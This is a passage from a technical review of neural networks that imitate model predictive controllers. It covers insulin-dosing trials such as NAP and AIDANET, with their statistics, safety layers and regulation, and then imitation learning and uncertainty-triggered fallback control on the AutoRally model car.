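Some commercial insulin systems already use MPC. DiabetesNet, a diabetes information site, describes the algorithm in Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ as an MPC that steers glucose into a range, combined with automatic correction doses and a separate safety system against low glucose. The University of Virginia (UVA) School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that Control-IQ grew out of UVA research and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for people aged two and over. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* explains that Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which in 2017 became the first automated system on the market, instead uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. A PID controller does not optimise a plan but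 calculates the dose from the current distance to the target, the accumulated past distance and the rate of change.

The evidence for automated insulin delivery in general is strong. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised time in range by almost 12 percentage points. There is much less evidence on networks that copy an insulin controller, and it comes mainly from two UVA trials, with 15 and 6 participants.

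### The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas

The first trial, led by Boris Kovatchev, compared UVA's own MPC algorithm, UMPC, with the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), a network trained to give the same doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, reports that NAP was trained on data from about 4.5 million simulated days with UMPC in control. Castillo and colleagues describe about the same amount, 12,328 simulated years, so NAP is presumably one of their networks.

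The investigators recruited 17 people, and 15 took part. They were between 22 and 68 years old and had lived with diabetes for 7 to 58 years. In this crossover trial, each participant spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each algorithm, in random order, and so served as their own comparison. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, all participants already used Control-IQ, and a week of data from their own pumps was used to initialise both algorithms. Meals and activities were the same in both sessions, and the experiment itself took up 18 of the 20 hours. Everyone knew which algorithm was in use.

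| | NAP (network) | UMPC (original) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Variability of glucose (coefficient of variation) | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

(Rodrigues and colleagues give 1.88% for the network's time below 70 mg/dL. The table uses the trial's own published figure.)

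After adjustment for glucose at the start of each session, time in range differed by one percentage point, or about 11 minutes in 18 hours. The adjustment matters because one session could directly follow the other, so food and insulin from the first might still affect the second. The investigators had set limits in advance on acceptable differences in time in range, below range and above range, and the results were within all of them. There were no serious adverse events. But according to the registry entry, 15 people were too few to test formally for non-inferiority, meaning that the network is not worse than the original by more than an agreed margin.

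The investigators also ran both algorithms on identical inputs and compared their recommendations, because different doses can produce similar glucose levels on an undemanding day. The average absolute difference was 0.031 units per hour, or 2.6 mU per five-minute decision. Even if every difference went in the same direction, the total would be only about three quarters of a unit a day. If the comparison includes the sessions in which the network was in control, it also measures the network's error in states that its own doses had produced. Distribution shift would appear in those states, and the result suggests that there was little of it on these fairly ordinary days.

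Doses are minutes apart, so the sixfold reduction in computing time matters only for the hardware. UVA's researchers argue that it makes the algorithm more suitable for pumps with little processing power. The trial did not test whether the network runs reliably on a pump's own chip, because both algorithms ran on a phone-based research platform connected to a research pump. The trial did show that the network can replace the optimiser for a day without noticeable harm.

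### Rare events and large dosing errors

The absence of serious adverse events in 15 sessions says little about how often they would occur in regular use. Suppose that each session with the network has the same probability p of a serious adverse event, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in 15 sessions is then (1 − p)¹⁵. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% follows from

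(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 18% per session. The actual rate is almost certainly far lower, but the evidence for that comes from experience with UMPC and from the simulations. The investigators would have needed 299 sessions without an event to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% per day would mean one serious event roughly every three years for a daily user.

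The participants were also at lower risk than many people with type 1 diabetes. The trial excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, had recently had ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids caused by lack of insulin), or had an HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over about three months) above 9%. Participants ate planned meals under supervision. A network that copies the controller well in these conditions could copy it less well during an illness or after a failed infusion, when the inputs differ.

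The average difference in dose can be small even if one dose is dangerously wrong. Over an 18-hour session, a difference of 0.031 units per hour adds up to 0.56 units, and over 15 sessions to 8.4 units. The average would be the same if the network had matched UMPC in every decision but one, and then given a participant 8.4 units too much. If one unit lowers that person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra insulin would eventually lower it by more than 300 mg/dL, which could kill. No such error occurred in the trial, but because the average alone cannot rule one out, a safety assessment also needs the largest difference and the circumstances in which it occurred.

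The largest difference between the network and the MPC observed in a trial covers only the inputs that occurred in it, whereas a certified error bound must cover every permitted input. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) prove that a large enough network can represent the MPC of a linear system exactly. Training on examples may still leave errors, so they also suggest ways to correct or quantify them.

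### A network of 11 Kb

UVA's second trial tested AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive NETwork), which automates more than NAP does. Most commercial systems are hybrid closed loops, in which the device adjusts the background supply of insulin but the patient still announces meals. AIDANET is a fully closed loop, designed to dose for unannounced meals, whereas the network of Chen and colleagues received the carbohydrate content of every meal in advance. According to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET*, AIDANET detects from the data when the user is eating and gives a quick priming dose before glucose rises too far.

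The earlier version of AIDANET was too large for the chip in a commercial pump. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), Pryor and colleagues replaced it with a miniature network that takes up 11 Kb of storage, down from about 3,500 Kb. Rodrigues and colleagues describe the network as a replacement for an MPC algorithm, but the trial's official title refers to a "smaller network version", so the program the miniature network copies may itself contain a network.

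Rodrigues and colleagues report the distribution of this network's errors as well as their typical size. When they compared doses afterwards, 99% of the network's microboluses (the small doses that the pump gives at short intervals) were within 31.7 mU of the original controller's. This is more informative than an average because it limits how many errors can be large. However, it puts no limit on the size of the worst 1% of errors, which amount to about three doses a day with a decision every five minutes. It also refers to microboluses, so it may not cover the larger priming doses, where a mistake would matter most.

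The two versions never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is a useful check because extra insulin would be especially dangerous then, but it is also when agreement is easiest. A sensible controller gives little or no insulin during a low, so both recommended doses may have been zero. Insulin acts slowly, so the doses that cause a low usually come earlier, while glucose is still above 70 mg/dL, and the two versions sometimes differed in that range.

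Six adults completed the trial, in which they used AIDANET for seven days and their usual treatment for another seven, in random order. With AIDANET, their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% with their usual treatment, a difference of about 45 minutes a day. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time with AIDANET, compared with 0.9%, a difference of about 10 minutes a day. There were no serious adverse events.

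Neither difference is reliable with so few people. A standard 95% interval for average time in range extends from about 58% to 75% for AIDANET and from about 48% to 79% for usual treatment. Comparing each person with themselves may be somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, but a few unusual meals could still produce a gap of three points. The increase in time below range could equally be chance or the first sign that dosing for unannounced meals increases it.

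A trial of six people is likely to reveal only common faults. If a fault caused a serious event in half of all users within a week, this trial would have had a less than 2% chance of missing it. If the fault affected one user in 20, the chance of missing it would have been about 74%. By the same calculation as before, no serious events among six people is compatible with a true rate of up to 39% per week of use. The trial does show that a network small enough for a pump can manage unannounced meals for about five days of everyday life without an obvious failure. However, participants still used a phone as part of the system, so this trial did not test the network on a pump's chip either.

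The participants also tried two forms of meal announcement, each for a single day. Time in range was 57.1% with carbohydrate counting and 70.5% with a simplified method called Easy Bolus. Carbohydrate counting is unlikely to have made control worse, and Rodrigues and colleagues mention cautious insulin settings and uncontrolled diets as possible explanations. One day per method in six people is too little data to rank the methods.

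The comparison with usual treatment also does not test how well the network copies the algorithm. It changes the algorithm and the handling of meals at the same time, and its result depends on how good the original algorithm is as well as how accurately the network copies it. In the NAP trial, the two sessions were meant to differ only in whether they used the algorithm or its copy. In the AIDANET trial, only the comparison of doses provides evidence that the copy is accurate.

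### Trials of fully automated dosing

The largest AIDANET trial with published results had 34 participants, including 12 adolescents. They used the system for five days under supervision in a hotel and seven days at home, and their results were compared with two weeks on their usual hybrid system. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* reports that average glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL (p = 0.013), while time below 70 mg/dL was not inferior. Meal doses that participants gave themselves fell from four a day to zero.

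These results are encouraging for fully automated dosing, but they add little about the miniature network. BiotechHunter's *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)*, which appears to be the registry listing for this trial, gives 20 October 2024 as the date by which the main data were complete. The trial of the miniature network began a month later, so the 34 participants probably used the larger version. Like the study of six adults, the 34-person trial compared AIDANET with other commercial systems, so it could not show whether a network had reproduced the doses of the program it came from.

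Two further trials also study the automation of dosing:

- UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* lists a trial with an expected 42 children, which is in progress and no longer accepts participants. It allows users to request correction doses and sets a tighter glucose goal.
- ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET* lists a trial, still enrolling, that compares fully closed, hybrid and mixed use of AIDANET at home. It also includes a period with commercial automated delivery.

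Both trials can show whether people do well on AIDANET, and the second can also show how much they gain from announcing meals. Neither listing describes a group using an MPC that the network learned from. Good results would make the whole system more credible, but a dosing error by the network would look the same in the glucose data as a weakness in the original design.

### Safety layers outside the network

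An insulin pump can have safeguards that do not depend on the dosing algorithm. It can cap hourly insulin, suspend delivery when glucose is low or predicted to go low, sound an alarm, or return to the patient's standard settings when the phone or sensor fails. These safeguards are a simple fallback for a neural network that has no constraints of its own.

The registry entries for the two trials describe the human safeguards. NAP ran under supervision in a hotel. For the miniature AIDANET, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* lists a supervised hotel stay followed by remote monitoring at home. Each participant also needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures for severe low glucose and lived with them or within about 30 minutes. Neither entry specifies which software safeguards remained active outside the network,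 but registry entries often omit such details, so there may have been some. The glucose results are for the whole system, so they cannot show how the network would have performed without whatever safeguards were in place.

Other trials in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues do describe such safety layers. PEPPER, a program that recommends mealtime doses, had fixed safety limits that restricted 5% of recommendations for the typical participant. A similar count for NAP or AIDANET would help show how safe the network is on its own. If the outer limits never intervened, the good results would be due to the network, but if they intervened often, the network would be less safe than the glucose data suggest. In another trial, Jacobs and colleagues reversed the roles, so that an MPC that accounted for exercise chose the dose, while a neural network predicted low glucose and suspended the pump.

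Each layer protects against only some errors. A cap on insulin would stop the single 8.4-unit error in the earlier calculation but might allow a moderate overdose that continued for hours. Suspending the pump cannot remove insulin already given. Returning to standard settings helps if the phone loses its connection, but only if the device detects the problem.

UMPC itself would be a more complete fallback. The investigators ran both algorithms on the same inputs, so a phone can evidently compute both doses, and a device could switch to UMPC whenever they differ by more than a set amount. This would catch copying errors that do not show up in an average. But a device that can run UMPC at every step does not need a copy of it, and a chip too small for the optimiser could use only the simpler layers. Comparing the doses would also miss any error that both algorithms share. If the sensor reads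 far too high, for example, both will recommend too much insulin.

Rodrigues and colleagues report that the NAP investigators called for rigorous training procedures, external safety supervision and regulatory oversight, because a network's reasoning is hard to inspect. Control-IQ uses a conventional dosing algorithm, but even there the designers did not rely on it entirely and included a separate system to protect against low glucose.

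### Regulation and availability

In the United States, researchers need an investigational device exemption from the FDA to test an unapproved high-risk device in people. The protocol for the NAP trial, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), states that UMPC had already received one and had been tested in earlier randomised trials. Both UMPC and the network counted as investigational in the NAP trial.

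The investigators present the encoding of an existing algorithm in a neural network as a new approach to regulation. A copy of UMPC can be checked against the original's doses, whereas a policy learned by trial and error has no reference for the correct dose in a given situation. As long as nobody changes the network after training, reviewers can run both programs on any number of simulated patients and examine every difference. The evidence already collected for UMPC then also supports the copy to some degree.

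This is a good argument for preferring a copy to a policy trained without a teacher, but it has limits. Reviewers would need to see the largest differences between the copy and the original, as well as the average, in situations chosen to be difficult. A faithful copy also reproduces the original's weaknesses, and UMPC penalizes but does not rule out plans in which glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. UMPC was not an approved product, so even perfect agreement with it would not show that the doses are good enough for general use.

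The FDA's formal requirements for automated dosing software are the same for an MPC and a network. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a device class for software that sets insulin doses automatically and works with compatible pumps and sensors. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and conditions of use, and show that people can operate the device safely. They must also show that the software communicates securely with the pump and sensor, keeps treatment safe when the connection fails, and reliably records what the device did. New products in this class normally have to be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A network that copied a marketed algorithm might therefore have an easier route than NAP, but matching the algorithm's doses would not by itself meet the other requirements.

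The small amount of clinical data is another obstacle. The trial that led to the approval of the MiniMed 670G followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months, or about 31 years of use in total. The network in the NAP trial ran for less than 13 days in total, and the miniature AIDANET ran for about six weeks at home in its trial.

No neural copy of an MPC for insulin seems to be on the market yet. In 2024, UVA School of Medicine said that NAP needed more research before patients could use it. Marc Breton, one of AIDANET's developers, said in UVA Health's *AI, Full Automation Could Expand Artificial Pancreas to More Diabetes Patients* (2025) that he expected his centre to deploy fully automated systems based on neural networks "over the next couple of years".

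Breton wants those systems to be adaptive, and Kovatchev hopes for networks that learn from their wearer's data. This would conflict with the argument for reviewing a frozen copy. Once a network adapts to its user, its doses are supposed to differ from the original's, so a difference no longer indicates an error. The FDA can approve certain future changes to AI software in advance if the manufacturer specifies what may change and how it will test the result. For a network that adapts to each patient, the manufacturer would need a safety test that does not rely on agreement with UMPC.

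## A scale-model car that learns from MPC and returns control to it

The studies that trained an insulin network on an MPC did not use the MPC after training. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have tried an MPC as both teacher and fallback on one type of vehicle. Their AutoRally car is a 22 kg off-road model, one metre long and a fifth of the size of a real car. In a first study, they trained a network on an MPC to drive the car round a dirt track. In a second, run in simulation, an MPC took back control when the network's output became too uncertain.

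### A teacher with better sensors

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, wanted the car to drive fast with cheap sensors. Their teacher is an MPC that locates the car using GPS and sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, which together cost more than $6,000. The learner is a network with about 10 million parameters. It receives one small camera image and the wheel speeds, from sensors that cost less than $500, and sets the steering and throttle 50 times a second. The teacher is privileged, like the insulin teacher of Chen and colleagues, but its extra information comes from real instruments instead of a simulator, so the same method can work outside simulation.

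The MPC plans two seconds ahead in 100 steps, using a model of the car fitted to 30 minutes of driving data. Its cost function penalises distance from the middle of the track, departure from a target speed of 7.5 m/s, sideways slipping and large commands. Only the first penalty takes account of the track's edges. It uses a formula, fitted to a survey of the track, whose value is zero along the centre line and about one in magnitude at either edge. With the published weights, driving along the edge adds about the same penalty per step as driving 1.6 m/s below the target speed. No constraint keeps the car on the track, and Pan and colleagues describe no terminal set, so this teacher, like the insulin one, has no guarantee to pass on to the network.

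The formula also describes only the track as surveyed. This MPC would drive into a box left on the centre line, because its instruments could not detect the box and its cost function could not account for it.

Pan and colleagues also extended the theory of DAgger from separate choices to continuous commands. Let a be the learner's command, a* the teacher's in the same state, and T the number of steps. The extra cost of letting the learner drive is then at most

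C × T × (average size of a − a*)

where the average covers the states that the learner visits. C is the most that a one-unit change in a single command can add to the total cost if the teacher drives from then on. A controller counts as an expert in their sense only if C stays the same however long the task is. For plain copying, the average covers the teacher's states instead, and C has to describe how well the learner recovers from a wrong command. That may get worse in proportion to the time remaining, which again gives growth with T².

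They assume that their MPC qualifies as an expert because it replans often from accurate measurements. This is plausible in the middle of the track. The assumption is weakest close to the edge, where safety matters most, because one wrong steering command at 8 m/s may make a crash unavoidable whichever controller drives next.

### Four minutes of training data

For plain copying, the MPC drove and the researchers recorded up to 12,000 examples, or four minutes of driving. For DAgger, they began with one minute of the MPC's driving and added up to three more one-minute runs. At each step of these runs, either the MPC or the learner drove, chosen at random. The MPC's share was 60% in the first run, 36% in the second and about 21% in the third. The researchers then tested each finished policy in three one-minute runs. The errors in the table are the average differences between the learner's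 commands and the MPC's, measured while the learner drove.

| Policy | Examples | Average speed | Share of the minute completed | Steering error | Throttle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC teacher | – | 6.05 m/s | 100% | – | – |
| Plain copy | 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| Plain copy | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 0.162 | 0.055 |
| Plain copy | 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 0.193 | 0.071 |
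| Plain copy | 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| DAgger, one round | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| DAgger, two rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 m/s | 100% | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| DAgger, three rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 m/s | 100% | 0.073 | 0.055 |

The DAgger policies matched the MPC's speed and finished every run. Policies trained only to imitate the MPC's demonstrations, on more than a minute of data, drove about as fast but lasted only 31 to 41 seconds on average. One of them crashed in a corner of the track that the demonstrations had hardly covered. A little practice was enough to prevent such crashes. The learner controlled the car for only about 24 seconds in the first round of DAgger.

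The plain copy trained on the least data also finished its runs, but only because it drove about 1 m/s more slowly. The copy trained on 6,000 examples crashed about halfway through. The two were equally good by average error, 0.108 over steering and throttle, but the slow copy erred mostly on throttle and the other mostly on steering.

Three runs per policy is very little evidence. By the calculation used for the insulin trials, three runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 63% per minute. Pooling all nine DAgger runs lowers the bound to 28%, but it treats three different policies as one. Pan and colleagues report the share of time completed instead of counting laps. At 6.07 m/s, a full run covers 364 m, or at most about six laps if the stated track length of roughly 30 m measures the oval from end to end.

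The fallback in this study was a person with a stop button and a remote control, who could override both the MPC and the network. During data collection, the researchers stopped runs that were about to end in a crash and excluded them from the training data. This protected a car that can take weeks to repair, but it also removed the states closest to a crash, where examples of how the MPC would recover were most needed for training.

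### Learning when to switch

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, gave the task of taking over to the MPC. Their network learned by plain copying, and it outputs a variance as well as a command. For each training example, the penalty is

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

where y is the MPC's command, μ the network's command and σ² the variance that it outputs. A large σ² makes an error cheaper, but the second term charges for it. For an error of a given size, the penalty is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Where the network typically misses by 0.1, training therefore pushes the variance towards 0.01. This number covers noise and information missing from the input. Monte Carlo dropout adds the uncertainty that comes from too little training data, and the system compares the total with a threshold. If the total is higher, the MPC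 takes over.

Earlier methods left the threshold to the programmer. Lee and colleagues find it with the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that suits rare events such as a switch:

1. Draw a batch of thresholds at random from a bell curve.
2. Try each one in a simulated run with a disturbance. The network drives until its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, and the MPC drives from then on.
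3. Give each run a score.
4. Keep the thresholds with the highest scores, set the bell curve to their mean and variance, and return to step 1.

The score has to reward using the network as well as completing the task. The MPC completes the task more reliably than the network, so if only success counted, the search would choose a threshold of zero and the MPC would always drive. Lee and colleagues therefore give one point for each step after the disturbance in which the network drives, none for a step in which the MPC drives, and T points at the end if the run succeeds, where T is the number of steps in the task.

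In a task of 500 steps with a disturbance at step 200, a threshold that triggers the handover at step 220, in time for the MPC to succeed, scores 20 + 500 = 520. A threshold that triggers it at step 260 and also succeeds scores 560, but one that triggers it at step 270, too late, scores only 70. The points for driving are always fewer than T, so any success scores higher than any failure, and the latest successful handover scores highest.

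This reward steers the search towards the last moment at which the MPC could still succeed in training, and it gives no points for a safety margin. A car that misses the obstacle by a centimetre scores more than one that switched earlier and missed it by a metre. Averaging the best few thresholds pulls the result back slightly from the limit, but in the plots for the simpler task, the learned thresholds lie between the values that succeeded and those that failed. If the real car were slightly faster than the simulated one, or the dirt slightly looser, such a threshold could be too high. A penalty for coming close to the obstacle would be a simple correction.

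### The cart-pole and the obstacle

The simpler task is a cart-pole, in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it by moving left and right. In one version, the network receives the exact position, angle and speeds. During the run, the simulator reduces a mass in the system from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the MPC has to take over from the network while the pole can still be recovered. Unless someone gave the MPC the new mass, it was also planning with a wrong model, and its frequent replanning made up for the error.

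In the other version, the network sees only greyscale images of the cart and has to infer the speeds from them. The disturbance is an object that was in none of the training images. Uncertainty grew more when the object was larger. With colour images, it depended so strongly on the object's colour that Lee and colleagues switched to greyscale. An object's colour and its size in the picture are poor guides to whether it endangers the cart, so the uncertainty appears to have measured how unusual the image was.

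The third test simulates the AutoRally car driving at 5 m/s. The network controls only the steering, using images of 80 × 160 pixels. It steers well until an unfamiliar obstacle comes into view. Its uncertainty then rises, and Lee and colleagues report that the MPC takes over in time to avoid the obstacle.

The network's training did not include the obstacle, but the search tunes the threshold through repeated encounters with it. The paper describes no test of a threshold tuned on one obstacle and then used with another. It plots rewards and successful and failed trials but gives no table of failure rates. Readers can see that the search settles on a threshold that often works, but they can't tell how often the finished system would crash.

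### Half a second at 5 m/s

Lee and colleagues mention under future work that in the driving simulator the uncertainty rises "far later than would be ideal", but they do not give the delay in seconds. If it were half a second, the car would travel 2.5 m, two and a half times its length. The equivalent for a full-size car is 12.5 m at 90 km/h.

Whether that matters depends on how much room the fallback needs. Let s be the distance at which the obstacle comes into view, v the speed, τ the delay and a the braking deceleration. The car can stop in time only if

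s − vτ ≥ v²/(2a)

With a deceleration of 5 m/s², stopping from 5 m/s takes 2.5 m. If the obstacle comes into view at 4 m, the car must start braking within 0.3 s. After a half-second delay, only 1.5 m is left, and the car hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s despite full braking. Swerving would not help either, because moving half a metre sideways at the same acceleration takes about 0.45 s, and the car covers 2.2 m in that time.

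As in the earlier braking example, even a perfect MPC cannot make up for a late takeover, and the network's uncertainty does not directly indicate when it is too late to take over.

There are probably two reasons why the uncertainty rises late. One is the camera. With a 90-degree field of view, an obstacle half a metre wide takes up about 4 of the image's 160 columns at a distance of 10 m, and 16 columns at 2.5 m. If uncertainty grows with the size of the object in the picture, as it did for the cart-pole, it will be low until the car is close. The other reason is that the variance refers to the present steering command. When an obstacle is still far ahead, driving straight on may be the right command for the moment, and every random version of the network can agree on it. Lee and colleagues suggest networks that carry their uncertainty forward in time. (A system that checks the planned path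 for a remaining way out asks the relevant question more directly.)

A fallback needs warnings that come early enough to act on, which a count of alarms doesn't measure. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests this by monitoring an MPC-based navigation system for signs that the controller is running out of options. The researchers took 85 simulated collisions that were preceded by an alarm and reran each with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented 82 of them. They had not yet compared this with braking at times without an alarm, so it isn't clear how much of the success is due to the timing.

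A monitor trained specifically to predict collisions can give longer warnings. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, report median warning times of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds for a simulated full-size car. At 5 m/s, those times would give the model car 14 to 21 m, which is ample room. However, half of the warnings come later than the median, and the safety of a fallback depends on those late warnings.

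### A fallback that the car may be unable to run

In every test by Lee and colleagues, the MPC had complete and exact state information while it produced the training data. The network sometimes had only a camera. The MPC needs the state again when it takes over, and a simulator can provide it. To avoid an unfamiliar obstacle, the MPC also needs the obstacle's position, but the paper does not describe how the MPC gets it.

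A real car with only the learner's sensors could not run the MPC teacher that trained it. Pan and colleagues designed their network so that a car could do without $6,000 worth of instruments, but a car that keeps the MPC as a fallback still has to carry them, along with a computer fast enough for the optimiser. The instruments have to be on before an emergency, because a state estimator that combines readings over time cannot produce a good estimate immediately.

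A car with this kind of fallback can still save power and computation, because the optimiser only has to run after a switch. Lee and colleagues describe long missions on which a robot would lack the power or computation to run MPC all the time, or a human expert could not stay attentive. However, their published algorithm never returns control to the network, so a long mission would need a second rule for deciding when the danger has passed.

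One way to handle the missing sensors is to use a fallback that needs less information. A car with a camera and wheel sensors can brake to a stop without knowing its position, which is safe enough on an empty dirt track but less so in fast traffic. Another way is to switch between networks that use different sensors. Lee, Wang and colleagues did this on the real AutoRally car in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (2018). They used 100 laps driven by an MPC to train three networks, which steered from GPS data, the left camera and the right camera respectively. At each step the car followed the network with the lowest uncertainty.

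To imitate broken sensors, the researchers shifted the GPS position off the track or drew grey bars across the images. Each network driving alone crashed quickly in all ten of its tests. With switching, the car completed three runs of 17 laps without a crash, although six laps of each run included disturbances. When the GPS signal was faulty, the GPS network's uncertainty rose by orders of magnitude, and its share of the steering fell from 73% to 23%. A faulty camera image only doubled the uncertainty of the network that used it. With both cameras disturbed, the camera networks still steered 16% of the time, although some of that was probably while the disturbance was off.

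These tests support uncertainty as a trigger better than the obstacle test does, because they used a real car and recorded what happened without switching. But the faults were severe, at least one network always had a good signal, and no MPC was available as a fallback. If an obstacle had made both camera networks uncertain, the system would have selected the GPS network, which cannot detect obstacles.

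### Letting the teacher intervene during training

During training, the problem of the missing sensors largely disappears, because the expert is running anyway. In Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, the expert takes over while the network is still learning. Lee and colleagues regard this method as the closest to their own. At each step, a computer runs the network N times with Monte Carlo dropout and counts how many of the resulting actions are within a distance τ of the expert's action:

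p̂ = (number of actions within τ of the expert's) / N

If p̂ is at least a chosen threshold p, the average of the network's actions controls the system; otherwise, the expert's action does. With p = 0.6 and ten runs, the network acts if six or more of its ten actions are close to the expert's. In an unfamiliar state, the ten actions usually spread out, so the expert takes over even if their average is right.

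In one test, a simulated car had to drive out of a room. The expert was a simple path-following controller that knew the car's exact position, while the learner had 100 noisy distance measurements. With DropoutDAgger, the combination of expert and learner scored as well as the expert alone, and the learner still gained enough practice to drive well. The paper measures safety by average reward and does not count dangerous events.

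The follow-up, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), has a stricter test. It replaces dropout with several separately trained networks and splits the rule into two conditions. The networks may act only if their average action is close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule) and they agree closely with one another (the doubt rule). The paper compares the two rules on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from every position. A run fails if the pendulum leaves the set of states from which the expert can still bring it to rest. This is the right definition of failure for a fallback, because it counts a takeover as too late even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

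With the doubt rule, none of the 180 training runs failed (six rounds, repeated 30 times). With the discrepancy rule, some runs failed at both settings tested. An untrained network will agree with the expert by chance in some dangerous states, and the discrepancy rule then lets it act there. The doubt rule lets the network act only near states for which it has examples.

This works because the expert in the test stays away from danger, so familiar states are safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this, and that the assumption fails where the expert regularly has to pass close to danger, as when a racing car brakes late for the same corner on every lap. The approach to the corner is familiar, so the doubt rule would let the network drive, however large its error. The discrepancy rule would catch the error, which is a reason to combine the two rules. Menda and colleagues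 left the choice of both thresholds to the user.

Most of these rules are practical only during training, because they need the expert to compute an action at every step. DropoutDAgger and the discrepancy rule compare the network's output with the expert's action. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later development of EnsembleDAgger, also has the expert supply an action at every step, so that switching involves no delay. As with UMPC on an insulin pump, a car that could run the expert at every step in everyday use would not need the network. Only the doubt rule works without the expert's action, and it is essentially the rule that Lee and colleagues apply after training.

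### Evidence on uncertainty as a trigger

The most favourable results for driving come from *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which tested Monte Carlo dropout and groups of separately trained networks in a simulator where a network keeps a car in its lane. Neither method needs examples of failure, because the alarm threshold is set from normal driving. An alarm counts as correct if it occurs within a set period before the car leaves the road. Both methods warned of most of the more than 250 failures several seconds ahead, and the groups of networks did so without false alarms.

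An uncertainty measure is well suited to detecting what caused the failures in that study. Some came from night-time driving or snow, which change the whole image long before the car leaves the road. Others came from faults that the researchers deliberately introduced into the network or its training. A single new object that appears a few metres ahead changes much less of the image and leaves less time to respond.

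Results for more advanced driving networks are much worse. *Centaur* (2025) reports how well uncertainty identified two existing planners' failures in a set of test situations. With one common measure, the share of failures detected ranged from 47.2% at the most sensitive threshold to 7.4% at the least sensitive. At the most sensitive threshold, the measure classified only 34.9% of all situations correctly. Since it detected 47.2% of the failures, it must have correctly classified fewer than 34.9% of the successes. It therefore raised a false alarm in more than 65% of the successes, a higher rate than the 47.2% at which it flagged failures.

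A second measure, used with the other planner, was somewhat informative, but it detected only 41.3% of failures and classified 68.3% of all situations correctly. Failures are rare in that test set, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than true ones.

Uncertainty also gives no warning when a network is confidently wrong. *TRIM* (2026) points out that object detectors are known to produce wrong results with high confidence, and that when they miss an object entirely, there may be no output for it whose confidence could be checked. A policy that maps images directly to steering has a similar weakness. If it responds to a pedestrian as it does to an empty road, all its random versions may agree on driving straight ahead.

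The particular measures may explain some of this. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which tests robots trained by imitation, scores calculated from a finished policy hardly separated successes from failures, while those from a separately trained detector did better. *InFeR* (2025) argues for building the detector into the policy, because an external one may miss the policy's actual weaknesses and raise too many alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a newer type of network gave better calibrated uncertainty than a Bayesian one when classifying the road ahead in a real racing car's software. Better calibration should make an uncertainty threshold more meaningful, but the study did not use the uncertainty to trigger a takeover.

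When a driving system does act on its uncertainty, the measured benefit can be small. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) added a simple uncertainty rule to a network that drives in simulation, and its driving score rose by 1.7%. Late detection is also a problem outside driving. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared failure detectors for robots, and the strongest existing one detected failures only after they had happened. The paper's own detector, which looks for warning signs in the sequence of actions, raised alarms earlier.

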